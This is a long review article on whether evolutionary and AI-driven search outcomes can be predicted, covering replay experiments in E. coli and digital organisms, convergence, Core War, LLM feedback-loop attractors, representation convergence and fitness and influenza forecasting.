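| Generations 30,500 to 32,500 | 4 of 30 | 5 of 150 | 4 of 800 |

The successes came from later founders than would be expected if the founders' age made no difference. The third experiment was not conclusive alone (p = 0.08), but the combined result was very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.0001). At least one potentiating mutation had probably arisen by generation 20,000.

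Citrate use remained improbable even after that. Only four of the 30 late-founded populations, or 13%, evolved it within 3,700 generations. Even someone who knew all these results should have predicted that any one population revived from generation 31,000 would not evolve citrate use in that time. In further tests with clones known to be potentiated, Blount estimated about 7 mutations to citrate use per 10 trillion cell divisions, far below the rate for an ordinary change of one DNA letter. The ancestor's rate was too low to measure, so potentiation raised the rate at least twofold and probably much more.

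Blount's genome sequencing showed that the final step was a gene duplication. *E. coli* has a gene for a citrate transporter that is normally silent when oxygen is present. The duplication placed a copy of this gene under the control of a DNA switch that is active when oxygen is present, which gave an existing gene a new use. The ability to use citrate was very weak at first, and further copies of the gene improved it. Blount also found that three branches of the population had coexisted for more than 10,000 generations and that all three included bacteria capable of evolving citrate use, which suggests that several mutations contributed to potentiation.

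Competition also affected when citrate use could evolve. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that citrate use would have been slightly beneficial even to the ancestor. But mutations that improved growth on glucose were much more beneficial at that time, and bacteria carrying them would have outcompeted any rare citrate user. Adaptation to glucose then made citrate use harmful for a while. By the time later mutations had made it slightly beneficial again, the large improvements on glucose had mostly run out, so citrate users could survive long enough to evolve better use of citrate.

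The interpretation is still in dispute. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) comes from a group that had obtained citrate-using *E. coli* by selecting directly for growth on citrate. The group's bacteria acquired similar mutations, which is good evidence that the ability is less exceptional than its single appearance in Lenski's flasks suggests. This does not contradict the replays, because potentiation depends on the environment as well as the genes. An outcome can be fairly easy to reach under direct selection even if it is rare and dependent on history when selection is mostly for something else.

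Replays also helped explain why, in another of the 12 populations, an early lineage with lower fitness eventually displaced a fitter one. Blount and colleagues describe how replays from four early clones showed that the eventual winners were more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations. Fitness was a poor guide to the lineages' potential, as benchmark scores sometimes were for self-modifying coding agents. In a replay with two species, a virus's chance of evolving a new way to enter *E. coli* depended on which mutations the bacteria had acquired while evolving alongside it.

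### Which replicator came first?

Digital organisms let researchers study how much depends on the first step. Avida, like Tierra, is a system of self-copying programs. C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017), in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, tested all 209 billion possible Avida programs of eight instructions and found 914 that could copy themselves, while no program of seven instructions could. The 914 belong to two types that copy themselves in different ways, and no single mutation turns a program of one type into one of the other.

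C G and colleagues then let ten populations evolve from each of the 914 programs. Nearly all the populations became fitter, but new abilities (logical operations on numbers) evolved only in those descended from one type of program, which makes up about three quarters of the total. If life in this world began with a single replicator, the chance event of which type came first would determine whether complex abilities could evolve within the time allowed, and an observer could forecast this by examining that replicator.

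Chance matters less if replicators arise often enough to compete. In 200 further runs, all 914 programs started together in one population, and the winners' ancestors came from a small region of the space of possible programs. Selection among the first replicators had made it somewhat easier to predict which of them would found the later population.

### A replay from every generation

Frozen samples taken 500 generations apart show only roughly when an outcome became likely. Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, measured potentiation at every generation. They used genetic programming, which evolves computer programs to perform a task. This is directed search, but the runs are small enough to replay tens of thousands of times.

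The task was to read a whole number and report whether it was small (below 1,000), large (above 2,000) or neither. Each run had 500 programs and lasted 200 generations. A program's fitness was the share of 100 training cases it answered correctly, and a full solution also had to pass 1,000 new cases. Of 1,000 runs from random starting programs, only three found a solution. More than half (529) never exceeded a fitness of 75%.

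Ferguson and Lalejini repeated the three successful runs with the same random numbers, which reproduced them exactly, and saved the whole population at every generation. They then started 100 replays from each saved population with new random numbers. Every replay stopped at generation 200, as the original run had. The potentiation at a given generation was the share of replays started from it that found a solution.

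In the first population, the best program's fitness was a poor guide to the chance of success. The best fitness jumped from 48% to 75% at generation 28, but the chance of success hardly changed. At generation 39 the chance rose from 1% to 40%, while the best fitness stayed at 75%. By generation 57, practically every replay succeeded, although the original population did not find its solution until generation 75.

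The second population's chance of success varied between 0% and 13% until generation 93, when it rose from 5% to 62%. The best fitness rose only from 75% to 76% at the same time. Its earlier jump to 75% was much larger, but the chance of success did not change comparably then.

In the third population, the best program got past 75% without any rise in potential, and the chance of success sometimes fell substantially. The population then got stuck at 99% fitness, and most replays from this stage still failed. The decisive change came at generation 170, almost at the same time as the solution.

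These jumps are much too large to be sampling noise, since a 40% chance measured from 100 replays has a standard error of about five percentage points. Their causes are less clear. In the second and third populations, the main line of descent acquired two mutations at the jump. Ferguson and Lalejini suggest separating the effects of such pairs with "engineered" replays, which start from populations that have only one of the two mutations. The first population's main line did not change at generation 39, so the cause must lie elsewhere in that population.

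Potential had to rise in these three runs, because Ferguson and Lalejini chose runs that succeeded, and any such run must go from a low chance of succeeding to certainty. Surprisingly, though, the rise was abrupt and had little to do with fitness.

Even a perfect forecaster could not have expected the jump at generation 39. The chance of success at generation 38 is the average of the chances at every possible next generation, weighted by how likely each one is. Since that average was about 1%, at most one possible next generation in 40 could have offered a 40% chance. (One success in 100 replays is compatible with a true chance of up to about 5%, which would raise the limit to one in eight.) A large, sudden rise in potential is therefore always improbable just before it happens, if the chance is measured correctly.

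### A harmful mutation that helped

In *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, Ferguson and Ofria (2023) looked for individual mutations that change the potential to evolve associative learning. Their Avida organisms had to follow a path by responding correctly to numerical cues. The cues for "left" and "right" were random numbers that differed between organisms, so a genome could not encode them and each organism had to learn them during its life. Only 16 of 200 populations evolved and kept this ability. Of the rest, 140 relied on correcting their mistakes.

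Ferguson and Ofria traced four successful lines of descent. They ran about 50 replays from every 50th step along each line and then from every step in the stretch where the chance of learning had risen most.

The largest jump, 64 percentage points, came from a mutation that made the organism less fit. Before the mutation, the program told left from right by checking which cue was the smaller number, which worked for only half of all organisms. The mutation replaced this check with a test of whether two numbers were equal, so it no longer mattered which cue was smaller. At first, the change only destroyed the program's partial learning. Six steps later, another mutation combined with it to make the organism much fitter than before, and full learning appeared 20 steps after that.

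Testing variants close to the mutant would not have revealed its promise either. After the harmful mutation, fewer of the nearby variants could learn, and those that could were less fit on average.

The biggest jumps in the other three lineages had little in common with this one. One of the three mutations was beneficial when it arose, and the other two had no visible effect on fitness. Learning followed 8 to 91 steps later. In one lineage, the chance that learning would evolve rose above 50% and then fell to about 20%, probably because later mutations broke useful code that the organism was not yet using. A further mutation then raised it to 92%.

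Four lineages are too few to establish what is typical, and three of them were the shortest paths to learning that Ferguson and Ofria found. With 50 replays per step, the difference between two neighbouring steps can have a standard error of about ten percentage points, so a few apparent jumps of 20 points or more among 100 steps may be noise, but a jump of 64 points is too large to be noise.

### Why replays come too late

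A replay can show when a past outcome became likely, but it is a poor way to forecast a search that is still running. Measuring the present chance of success means running many copies to the end, and Ferguson and Lalejini point out that this takes longer than letting the original finish. Even in parallel, the copies would finish no sooner than the original unless they ran on faster machines. Ecoffet and colleagues' 2020 proposal to fork a search in progress has the same problem.

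Replays also need an outcome that has already occurred at least once. If every run has failed, the measured chance of the outcome will probably be zero at every replayed point, and the replays will not show which run came closest. Choosing the run with the highest fitness would not solve this, because a population's fitness can change independently of its potential to reach the outcome. It is also unknown whether the events that helped one population would help another.

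The three solved runs in the 2026 experiment lasted 75, 120 and 172 generations before success, so 100 replays from each generation make about 36,700 in total. If all of them ran to generation 200, they took about 24 times as many generations as the original 1,000 runs combined. An experimenter can avoid most of this computation by first replaying from widely spaced generations and adding more only where the chance of success changes, but this could miss a rise that soon reverses.

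Replaying searches that use language models takes much more computation. Replaying the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 517-processor-hour run on SWE-bench 100 times from each of ten evenly spaced points would take more than 250,000 processor-hours. Storage would be a smaller problem, because such systems already keep their earlier agents. A coarser experiment, with 20 replays from the start and 20 from the halfway point, would take far less computation, equal to about 30 full runs, and would be enough to tell a 10% chance of some outcome from a 60% chance.

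## Outcomes that recur across independent runs

Besides replaying one search from an earlier point, researchers can compare searches with different pasts and look for outcomes that arise in many of them. A forecaster has some reason to expect a recurring outcome to appear again, but the strength of that reason depends on why the outcome recurs.

### Why outcomes recur

Suppose 20 laboratories evolve bacteria with the same antibiotic, and in 18 of them the bacteria end up pumping the drug out. This could have at least four causes:

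- *Selection for the same function.* Pumping is the best way to survive this drug, so selection favours it wherever it appears.
- *Physical or developmental constraint.* The structure of the cell rules out most alternatives.
- *Shared ancestry.* All the laboratories bought the same strain, which already had a weak pump.
- *A shared source of variation.* The mutation that improves the pump happens a thousand times more often than any other useful mutation, so it usually arrives first, even if another solution would work better.

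Only selection for the same function would by itself make pumping recur from other starting points. An experimenter can test for the other causes one at a time. Using unrelated strains removes the shared ancestry, adding a chemical that makes different mutations common changes the source of variation, and switching to a microbe with a different kind of cell, such as yeast, changes the constraints. If pumping still recurs after all three changes, selection for the function is the best remaining explanation.

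Constraint can produce striking regularities even when they have no functional advantage. Adult centipedes have from 15 to more than 150 pairs of legs, but the number of pairs is almost always odd, probably because of how their segments form and not because odd numbers help them walk. Most natural cases have several causes. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, both evolved camera-like eyes partly because of selection for sight and the laws of optics, and partly because they inherited light-sensitive proteins and some of the genes that control eye development from a common ancestor.

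### Convergence in nature

Biologists call the independent evolution of similar traits convergence. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris collected many examples in *Life's Solution* (2003), including echolocation in bats and dolphins. He argued, against Gould, that the number of workable solutions is limited and that evolution finds them repeatedly. He considered something like human intelligence close to inevitable.

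The *Anolis* lizards of the Caribbean come closer to a controlled experiment. On Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico, they evolved into as many as six types, each suited to a different part of the vegetation. For example, those that perch low on tree trunks and hunt on the ground have long legs for running, while those that creep along twigs have short ones. DNA shows that lizards of the same type on different islands are usually not each other's closest relatives, so the types must have evolved repeatedly.

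Four of the six types occur on all four islands, one on three and one on two, for a total of 21 out of 24 possible combinations. This rate is high partly because biologists recognise a type as one of the six only if it occurs on more than one island. Some species fit none of the types, such as the large Cuban lizards that crush snails with blunt teeth. All these lizards also inherited the same basic body and sticky toe pads, so evolution had a similar starting point on each island.

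The lizards fit the overall finding of Blount, Lenski and Losos's 2018 review that close relatives often evolve alike and distant relatives do so less often. A forecaster should therefore give most weight to what close relatives did in similar surroundings. Blount and colleagues also warn that it is hard to say how common convergence is.

One reason is that biologists count convergences but rarely count outcomes that happened once. No other animal has an elephant's trunk, and nobody knows how many lineages could have evolved one but did not. Human-level intelligence is the most important example. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, looks to natural evolution for guidance on building intelligent machines, but concedes that he is reasoning from "a sample size of one". Even that one case tells us little about how likely intelligence is to evolve, because only planets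 where it evolved have anyone to observe it. We would find ourselves on such a planet whether intelligence arises on nearly every planet with life or on one in a billion.

Conway Morris's side can reply that whether an outcome is unique depends on how it is described. Apes, crows and octopuses evolved good problem-solving separately, so "an animal that solves new problems" has recurred even though "an animal that writes books" has not. But this also weakens the list of convergences. An octopus's eye and ours are different outcomes if the description includes the nerve fibres, which in the octopus leave from behind the retina and so create no blind spot. A count of recurrences means much more if someone chooses the description and the lineages to check before looking at the results.

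### Core War

In a computer experiment, researchers can make those choices beforehand and repeat the search as many times as their computing resources allow. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) did this with Core War, a 1984 programming game in which programs called warriors try to destroy each other.

The warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction, and the machine executes one instruction from each warrior in turn. Nothing separates code from data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponents or itself. Any process that executes a DAT instruction ends at once, so one simple strategy is to scatter DATs through the memory, where an opponent may execute one. Other warriors copy themselves to many places or scan for opponents before attacking. A warrior can also start extra processes, and it loses only when all its processes have ended.

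In a battle between N warriors, N points are available, spread evenly over the length of the battle. The warriors still alive at each moment split that moment's points equally. If one of two warriors dies halfway through, it gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5.

The experiment takes its name from the Red Queen hypothesis. It starts with a single warrior and evolves a second to score well against it. Each later round evolves a new warrior to score well in a battle that includes all the earlier champions, which stay unchanged.

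Each round is an evolutionary search in its own right, and it uses an algorithm called MAP-Elites. This divides the possible behaviours into a grid and keeps only the best individual found so far in each cell. Here one axis was the number of processes that a warrior started, and the other was how much of the memory it used. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Pick a warrior from a random occupied cell.
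2. Have a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, rewrite it.
3. Run battles to measure the new warrior's score and behaviour.
4. Put it in the cell for its behaviour if that cell is empty or holds a lower scorer.

A weak warrior with unusual behaviour can therefore survive and serve as a stepping stone. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, which keeps only the best warrior, the search did worse, especially in later rounds.

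One round was enough to beat a particular opponent but not to produce a good all-rounder. The researchers evolved a specialist against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the specialists beat or tied 96.3% of the human warriors, but the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9%.

The main experiment consisted of 96 runs of many rounds, each starting from a different human warrior. The researchers tested the champions in one-on-one battles against 317 human warriors and followed three quantities:

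| Quantity | How they measured it | Change over the rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generality | Share of the 317 opponents that a champion beats or ties | Rose |
| Behaviour | A champion's list of scores against the 317 opponents | Became more similar across runs |
| Source code | An embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text | Stayed about as varied across runs |

The champions came to fight more alike while their code remained different. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution in nature and say it suggests a "universal attractor" in behaviour.

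They also looked for rock-paper-scissors cycles among trios of champions. Training against up to ten past champions, instead of only the latest, reduced the number of such cycles by 77%. The training selects for this almost directly, because there could be no cycles if every champion beat all its predecessors, and training against ten predecessors selects far more strongly for beating them than training against one does.

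### How universal is the attractor?

The runs started from 96 different warriors, so shared ancestry probably doesn't explain the convergence. Selection may have favoured warriors that start many processes, because an opponent has to stop every one of them to win. Across 1,920 grids, these warriors tended to score best.

But the convergence is weak: it does not appear in every run and can be detected only statistically, over many runs. The variation in behaviour also falls roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so each tenfold increase in rounds removes about the same amount. If the first ten rounds removed a fifth of the variation, for example, removing all of it would take about 100,000 rounds. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that full convergence would take exponentially many rounds. A forecaster could therefore predict a slight drift towards the attractor, but not where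 any particular run would be.

Some of the convergence may also simply reflect improvement. Results against an opponent vary most across runs when half the runs produce a champion that beats it, and vary much less when 90% do. Champions that beat well over half of the 317 opponents will therefore look more alike as they get better, even if they win in different ways. A new set of opponents might reveal differences that these 317 do not.

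The most serious problem is that every run used the same language model with the same instructions and sample programs. GPT-4.1 mini may tend to produce a certain kind of warrior whenever it is prompted to improve one, in which case the runs would converge with little help from selection. The source code stayed varied, which is some evidence against this, although an embedding may miss similarities in how programs work. Repeating the experiment with several models, or with random mutations, would be a much better test. So would a control in which the language model rewrites warriors as usual but the survivors are picked at random.

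Within each run, behaviour also changed more slowly as the rounds went on. Kumar and colleagues point out that this is partly a result of the design. The tenth champion makes up a tenth of the next warrior's opposition and the hundredth only a hundredth, so each new champion changes the task less. In later rounds, the search is more like a directed search for a good all-rounder.

A finished warrior's success was partly predictable from its source code. A linear formula based on the embeddings explained about 46% of the variance in generality among warriors not used to fit it (R² = 0.461). The researchers see this as a possible challenge to Wolfram's view that nobody can predict a complex system without running it. The challenge is modest, because generality is an average over 317 opponents, and averages are often predictable even when single battles are not. The language model also named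 its warriors, for example "Ring Warrior Enhanced v9". If the embedded text included these names, the formula may have relied partly on version numbers, since a higher number means a later and usually better warrior.

### Language models fed their own output

When a language model repeatedly rewrites its own output, no selection takes place. Anything that recurs must come from the model, the instructions or the starting text, so these loops show how much recurrence a shared source of variation can produce without selection.

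In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a text and told it to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. A fresh copy of the model then received the result and the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. They used six models and 20 starting texts, with five chains for each combination, and measured each text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

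To locate an attractor, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

final value = I + s × starting value.

The slope s is the share of any initial difference between two texts that remains after the chain. If s is between −1 and 1, repeated chains approach I/(1 − s), where I is the intercept. This value is the attractor's position, and 1 − s is its strength. If the intercept is 8 and the slope is 0.2, for example, the position is 10. Texts with difficulties of 5 and 20 would end the first chain at 9 and 12, and the second at 9.8 and 10.4.

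By this measure, every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and most texts quickly lost any toxicity they had. Looser instructions produced stronger attractors, with "continue" producing the strongest, followed by "take inspiration" and then "rephrase". The starting text therefore mattered most under "rephrase", which gave the model the least freedom. The attractors' positions varied between models. For instance, GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini tended to lengthen them.

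A single step predicted the long run poorly. In one condition, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after the first step but more toxic by the ninth. The straight-line fit can also represent only one attractor. For both Llama models, the positivity of texts settled around two separate values, and a line fitted to such data may place the attractor between them, where few texts end up.

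Paraphrasing is even more constrained. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in succession. The results soon alternated between two similar versions, even when four different models took turns. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, found short cycles mainly when the model always chose the most probable next word. Under that rule, one model alternated endlessly between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When models chose words partly at random, they often kept producing new sentences for much longer.

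The two results are compatible. Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates at each step and kept the most probable, which removed much of the randomness. They also looked for similar wording, whereas Geng and colleagues counted exact repeats. Any deterministic process with a finite number of states eventually repeats, so the interesting findings are how short the cycles are and how soon they begin. The starting text had some influence here too, because longer sentences usually led to more distinct versions.

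### Loops of images and text

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected two models in a loop. One generated an image from a description, the other described the image in at most 50 words, and the new description became the next prompt. The researchers used novelty search to select 100 very different prompts and ran each at seven levels of randomness, for a total of 700 runs of 100 cycles each.

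The original subject usually disappeared. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved on to people reading in a library, and ended in a luxurious red room. The size of the changes from one cycle to the next levelled off after about 20 cycles. The final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night and palatial interiors. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music" and suspect it reflects the stock photographs and tourist pictures in the training data.

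The number 12 is less reliable than it sounds. A clustering algorithm will divide almost any collection into groups, and the same method found between 14 and 20 groups when the researchers analysed each level of randomness separately. Some groups are very broad, such as "domestic scenes and food imagery". The recurrence of lighthouses from unrelated prompts is better evidence of recurring outcomes than the exact count. It would still help to know how well a prompt predicts which motif its run will reach, since the prompt can still determine whether a run reaches a cathedral or a lighthouse even when its original subject disappears.

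It is also unclear whether the motifs are permanent. In a few longer runs, the loop mostly stayed with the motif it had reached by cycle 100 but occasionally switched to another. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that consecutive images in its image-description loops were already quite similar from the second cycle. This shows that each run slows down, but not that different runs end in the same place.

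In another test with four image generators and four describing models, the choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variance in how much the descriptions changed from step to step, while the choice of image generator explained only 0.2%. The describing model selects what to include in a 50-word description, and the next image can't preserve details that the description omits.

### Conversations between models

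*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) studied 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies moved towards a style characteristic of that model. The same happened when the roles were neutral instead of opposing, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar regions. When two different models debated, they shifted towards each other by different amounts. For example, Claude Haiku influenced its partners strongly, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

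The evidence for separate regions is weaker than Ko and Geiping suggest. Their separation score divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and they treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation. But the numerator already includes the spread of both models, so the score exceeds 1 for any data. Two models with equal spreads and completely overlapping replies would score 2, and half of the eight reported scores are lower. The plots and the repeated runs are better evidence. Ko and Geiping also subtracted the average for each topic before comparing replies, so the attractors concern how a model talks, not what it talks about.

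Ko and Geiping also describe an observation Anthropic published in 2025. In more than 90% of open-ended conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of mostly symbols.

In all these experiments, where the text settles depends heavily on the model. A forecaster who has watched a model in a loop can make useful predictions about where it will settle from a new starting text, but may have to start over when a developer replaces the model. Most of the models tested were small or are now old, so the specific attractors are probably out of date. The results still bear on the Core War experiment, because they show that a language model can make separate runs end up alike even when nothing selects among its outputs.

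### Do neural networks learn the same representations?

A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, its representation of that input. A good image model, for example, gives two photographs of beaches similar lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that different networks are converging on the same representation as they become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text. It proposes that they are converging toward a statistical model of the reality behind both the images and the text.

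One study compared networks by their nearest neighbours. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures, it found the ten pictures that an image model placed closest to it and the ten captions that a language model placed closest to its caption, then counted how many belonged to the same pairs. Two matches out of ten gave a score of 0.2. Better language models matched image models more closely. Among 78 image models, the more capable ones also resembled each other more than the weak ones did.

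The highest scores between image and language models were only about 0.16. This is well above the chance level of about 0.01 (10/1,023), but it means the two models share fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. More detailed captions raised the scores, so part of the mismatch probably arises because short captions omit much of what a picture shows.

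*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the representations are unrelated. One reason is that longer lists of numbers look more alike by chance. Another is that networks with more layers have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly paired the pictures with shuffled captions, reran the whole comparison each time, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

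This greatly weakened the evidence for convergence in overall geometry. The correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one standard measure, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks become more similar in which items they represent as neighbours, but not in how far apart they place them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes the emphasis on neighbours. Unlike the others, the measures that survived the correction cover small neighbourhoods instead of the whole collection, and they compare which items are related instead of numerical distances. Either difference could explain why they survived, so relations on a larger scale might also be similar across networks.

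The causes of the convergence are hard to separate too. Huh and colleagues mainly credit the tasks, because fewer representations work for a network that must do many things well. They add that larger networks are more likely to find a good representation and that training favours simple solutions. These pressures resemble selection for the same function under constraint. But Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers tend to build systems that imitate people and suit the available hardware. Many networks also share designs and training data, so they resemble related lizards on neighbouring islands more than independent origins of life.

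Comparing image models with text models avoids some of this overlap, because a model trained only on pictures shares no training examples with one trained only on text. But people still chose what to photograph and what to write about, so the two collections may reflect the same human interests as well as the same reality. Networks that succeed at the same task can also differ internally, as the two kinds that drew Picbreeder's skull did.

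## Statistical laws and short-range forecasts

Independent runs may produce different outcomes but similar statistics. Suppose 300 different mutations would each make a bacterium grow about 5% faster. A guess at which one will spread first has about one chance in 300 of being right, but a prediction that growth will improve by about 5% will probably be right, because any of the 300 gives that result. Averaging over many events also makes prediction easier, because lucky and unlucky events partly cancel. This is why the distribution of traits in Ispolatov and Doebeli's chaotic model was predictable, and why a Core War program's average score was easier to predict than the result of a single battle. Such statistics can help predict how fast or how often changes will occur, but not which ones.

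### Fitness in Lenski's flasks

Lenski's 12 *E. coli* populations supply an unusually well-tested curve. Researchers measure fitness by letting evolved bacteria compete with a reference strain, usually the ancestor, and dividing one growth rate by the other. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two formulas to 50,000 generations of these measurements. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give them as

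hyperbola: w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)

power law: w = (1 + 0.00515t)^0.095

where w is the average fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. Both curves rise steeply and then slow down. The hyperbola can never exceed 1.70. The power law has no upper limit, but each doubling of time eventually adds only about 7%. It gives a gain of 46% in the first 10,000 generations and a fitness of only 2.25 after a million.

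The power law made the better forecasts. When the researchers fitted it to the first 20,000 generations alone, it predicted the later ones accurately, while the hyperbola was always too low. Lenski and colleagues then ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations:

| Generations | Gain predicted by hyperbola | Gain predicted by power law | Measured gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
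| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |

Only the second row is a real forecast, because the formulas had been fitted to data up to generation 50,000. The power law's prediction in that row was too low, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). If the power law is wrong, it probably underestimates how much the bacteria can still improve.

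Lenski (2017) reports in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* that after 50,000 generations, a typical population was about 70% fitter than the ancestor, and two typical populations differed in fitness by only a few percent. Their mutations were less alike. In lineages with normal mutation rates, just 2% of the genes contained more than half of the mutations that changed a protein, but two populations rarely had exactly the same mutation. A forecaster could therefore have predicted fitness closely and made good guesses about which genes would mutate, but would almost always have been wrong about the exact DNA change.

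Some differences between populations lasted. Half of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates. Lenski and colleagues tested nine populations, and the three with high mutation rates were fitter than the other six. Another population was at least 4% less fit than any other. Beneficial mutations usually help less fit bacteria more, so it should have been catching up, but it improved the least.

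Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski derived the power law from a model in which lineages with different beneficial mutations compete, and each mutation helps less in a fitter bacterium. But a good fit is weak evidence for this explanation. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing fitness curve can barely be used to distinguish between competing models, including some in which mutations do not interact directly. In his doctoral thesis, Wiser (2015) found the same kind of power law in the digital organisms of Avida, in both the simplest and the most complex environments. A forecaster may therefore be able to use the curve without knowing what causes it, but must still observe a system for a while to estimate the curve's constants.

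### How often novelties appear

As a text gets longer, the number of different words in it keeps growing, but more and more slowly. Under Heaps' law, the number of different items D in a sequence of length N is roughly proportional to N^β, with β between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, a text 100 times as long has only ten times as many different words.

Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, found this pattern in four collections of data. The exponent was 0.45 for words in books, 0.56 for artists and 0.68 for songs on the music site Last.fm, 0.77 for edits to Wikipedia pages, and 0.78 for the tags that people attached to web bookmarks. To explain the pattern, they extended Pólya's urn, which can never produce a new colour:

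1. Draw a ball at random and record its colour.
2. Return it with ρ more balls of that colour.
3. If nobody has drawn that colour before, also add ν + 1 balls, each of a brand-new colour.

The third step represents Stuart Kauffman's idea of the "adjacent possible", the things one step away from what already exists. Each discovery makes others possible, as when a new web page links to other pages.

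The exponent follows from counting balls. After t draws that have produced D colours, about νD balls have colours that nobody has drawn, because each discovery adds ν + 1 such balls and uses up one. If discoveries are rare, the urn holds about ρt balls in total. The chance that the next draw is new is then

dD/dt ≈ νD/(ρt),

so D grows in proportion to t^(ν/ρ). With ν = 5 and ρ = 8, the exponent is 0.625, and ten times as many draws produce about 4.2 times as many colours. If ν is larger than ρ, novelties eventually appear at a constant rate. An older urn, in which new colours appear but do not trigger others, gives only logarithmic growth, as *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) points out.

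A forecaster has to estimate β from the record so far and extrapolate, because nobody can look up ν and ρ for a real system such as music listeners. Even if the exponent is known, the number of novelties remains uncertain. One version of the urn is equivalent to the two-parameter Poisson-Dirichlet process, a standard statistical process, according to *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (2025). In that process, D divided by t^β settles at a different random value in each run, much as the share of red balls does in Pólya's urn. Two runs with identical rules can therefore have the same exponent while one produces twice as many novelties as the other.

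Heaps' law is also weak evidence that novelties trigger each other, because random draws from a fixed distribution with enough rare items can produce the same growth. Tria and colleagues acknowledge this, so they checked whether related events clustered in time. Songs by the same artist clustered more than in a shuffled record, and so did Wikipedia pages first created from the same parent page. To reproduce the clustering, Tria and colleagues had to label the balls in the urn so that related ones were more likely to follow each other.

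The urn model cannot predict which novelty comes next. In the basic version, every undrawn ball is equally likely to be drawn next, and balls differ only in colour. Tria and colleagues leave the processes that create new things, including exaptation, in a "black box". Many of the novelties they studied were new only to one person, such as a song a listener had not heard before. They present the extension to biology and technology as speculation.

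### Forecasting influenza

Influenza offers regular tests of forecasts about which variants will succeed. Most flu vaccines take six to eight months to make, so the World Health Organization has to choose the strains about a year before the season's peak. The fastest-evolving subtype, A/H3N2, changes three or four amino acids a year in hemagglutinin, the surface protein that antibodies mainly target.

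In 2014 Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig published a model that multiplies each strain's current share by e^f, where f is its estimated fitness over the coming year, and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. If a strain has a 20% share and its f is 1 higher than every other strain's, its 20 becomes 54 and its forecast share is 54/(54 + 80), or 40%. The model raises f for mutations at sites that antibodies recognise and lowers it for mutations elsewhere, which are more likely to be harmful to the virus. It correctly predicted 93% of the clades that grew and 76% of those that declined, according to *The effects of a deleterious mutation load*. *Predicting evolution from the shape of genealogical trees* reports that a method using only the branching of the virus's family tree was about as accurate at picking the ancestors of next season's viruses.

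Later tests were less encouraging. Huddleston, Barnes and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating genotypes and phenotypes improves long-term forecasts of seasonal influenza A/H3N2 evolution*, compared year-ahead models with the simple forecast that nothing will change. They measured error as the average number of amino acids by which the predicted and actual populations differed. They developed the models on data from 1990 to 2015 and then tested them on the next four years:

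| Forecast | Error, 1990–2015 | Error, 2015–2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Family-tree branching and harmful mutations | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| Antibody tests and harmful mutations | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Best possible from existing strains | 2.6 | 2.3 |

The best model in the first period did worse in the second than a forecast of "no change". The model that used laboratory tests of how well antibodies recognise each strain did better in the second period, but it closed only about a fifth of the gap between "no change" and the best possible forecast. The second period included only eight forecast dates.

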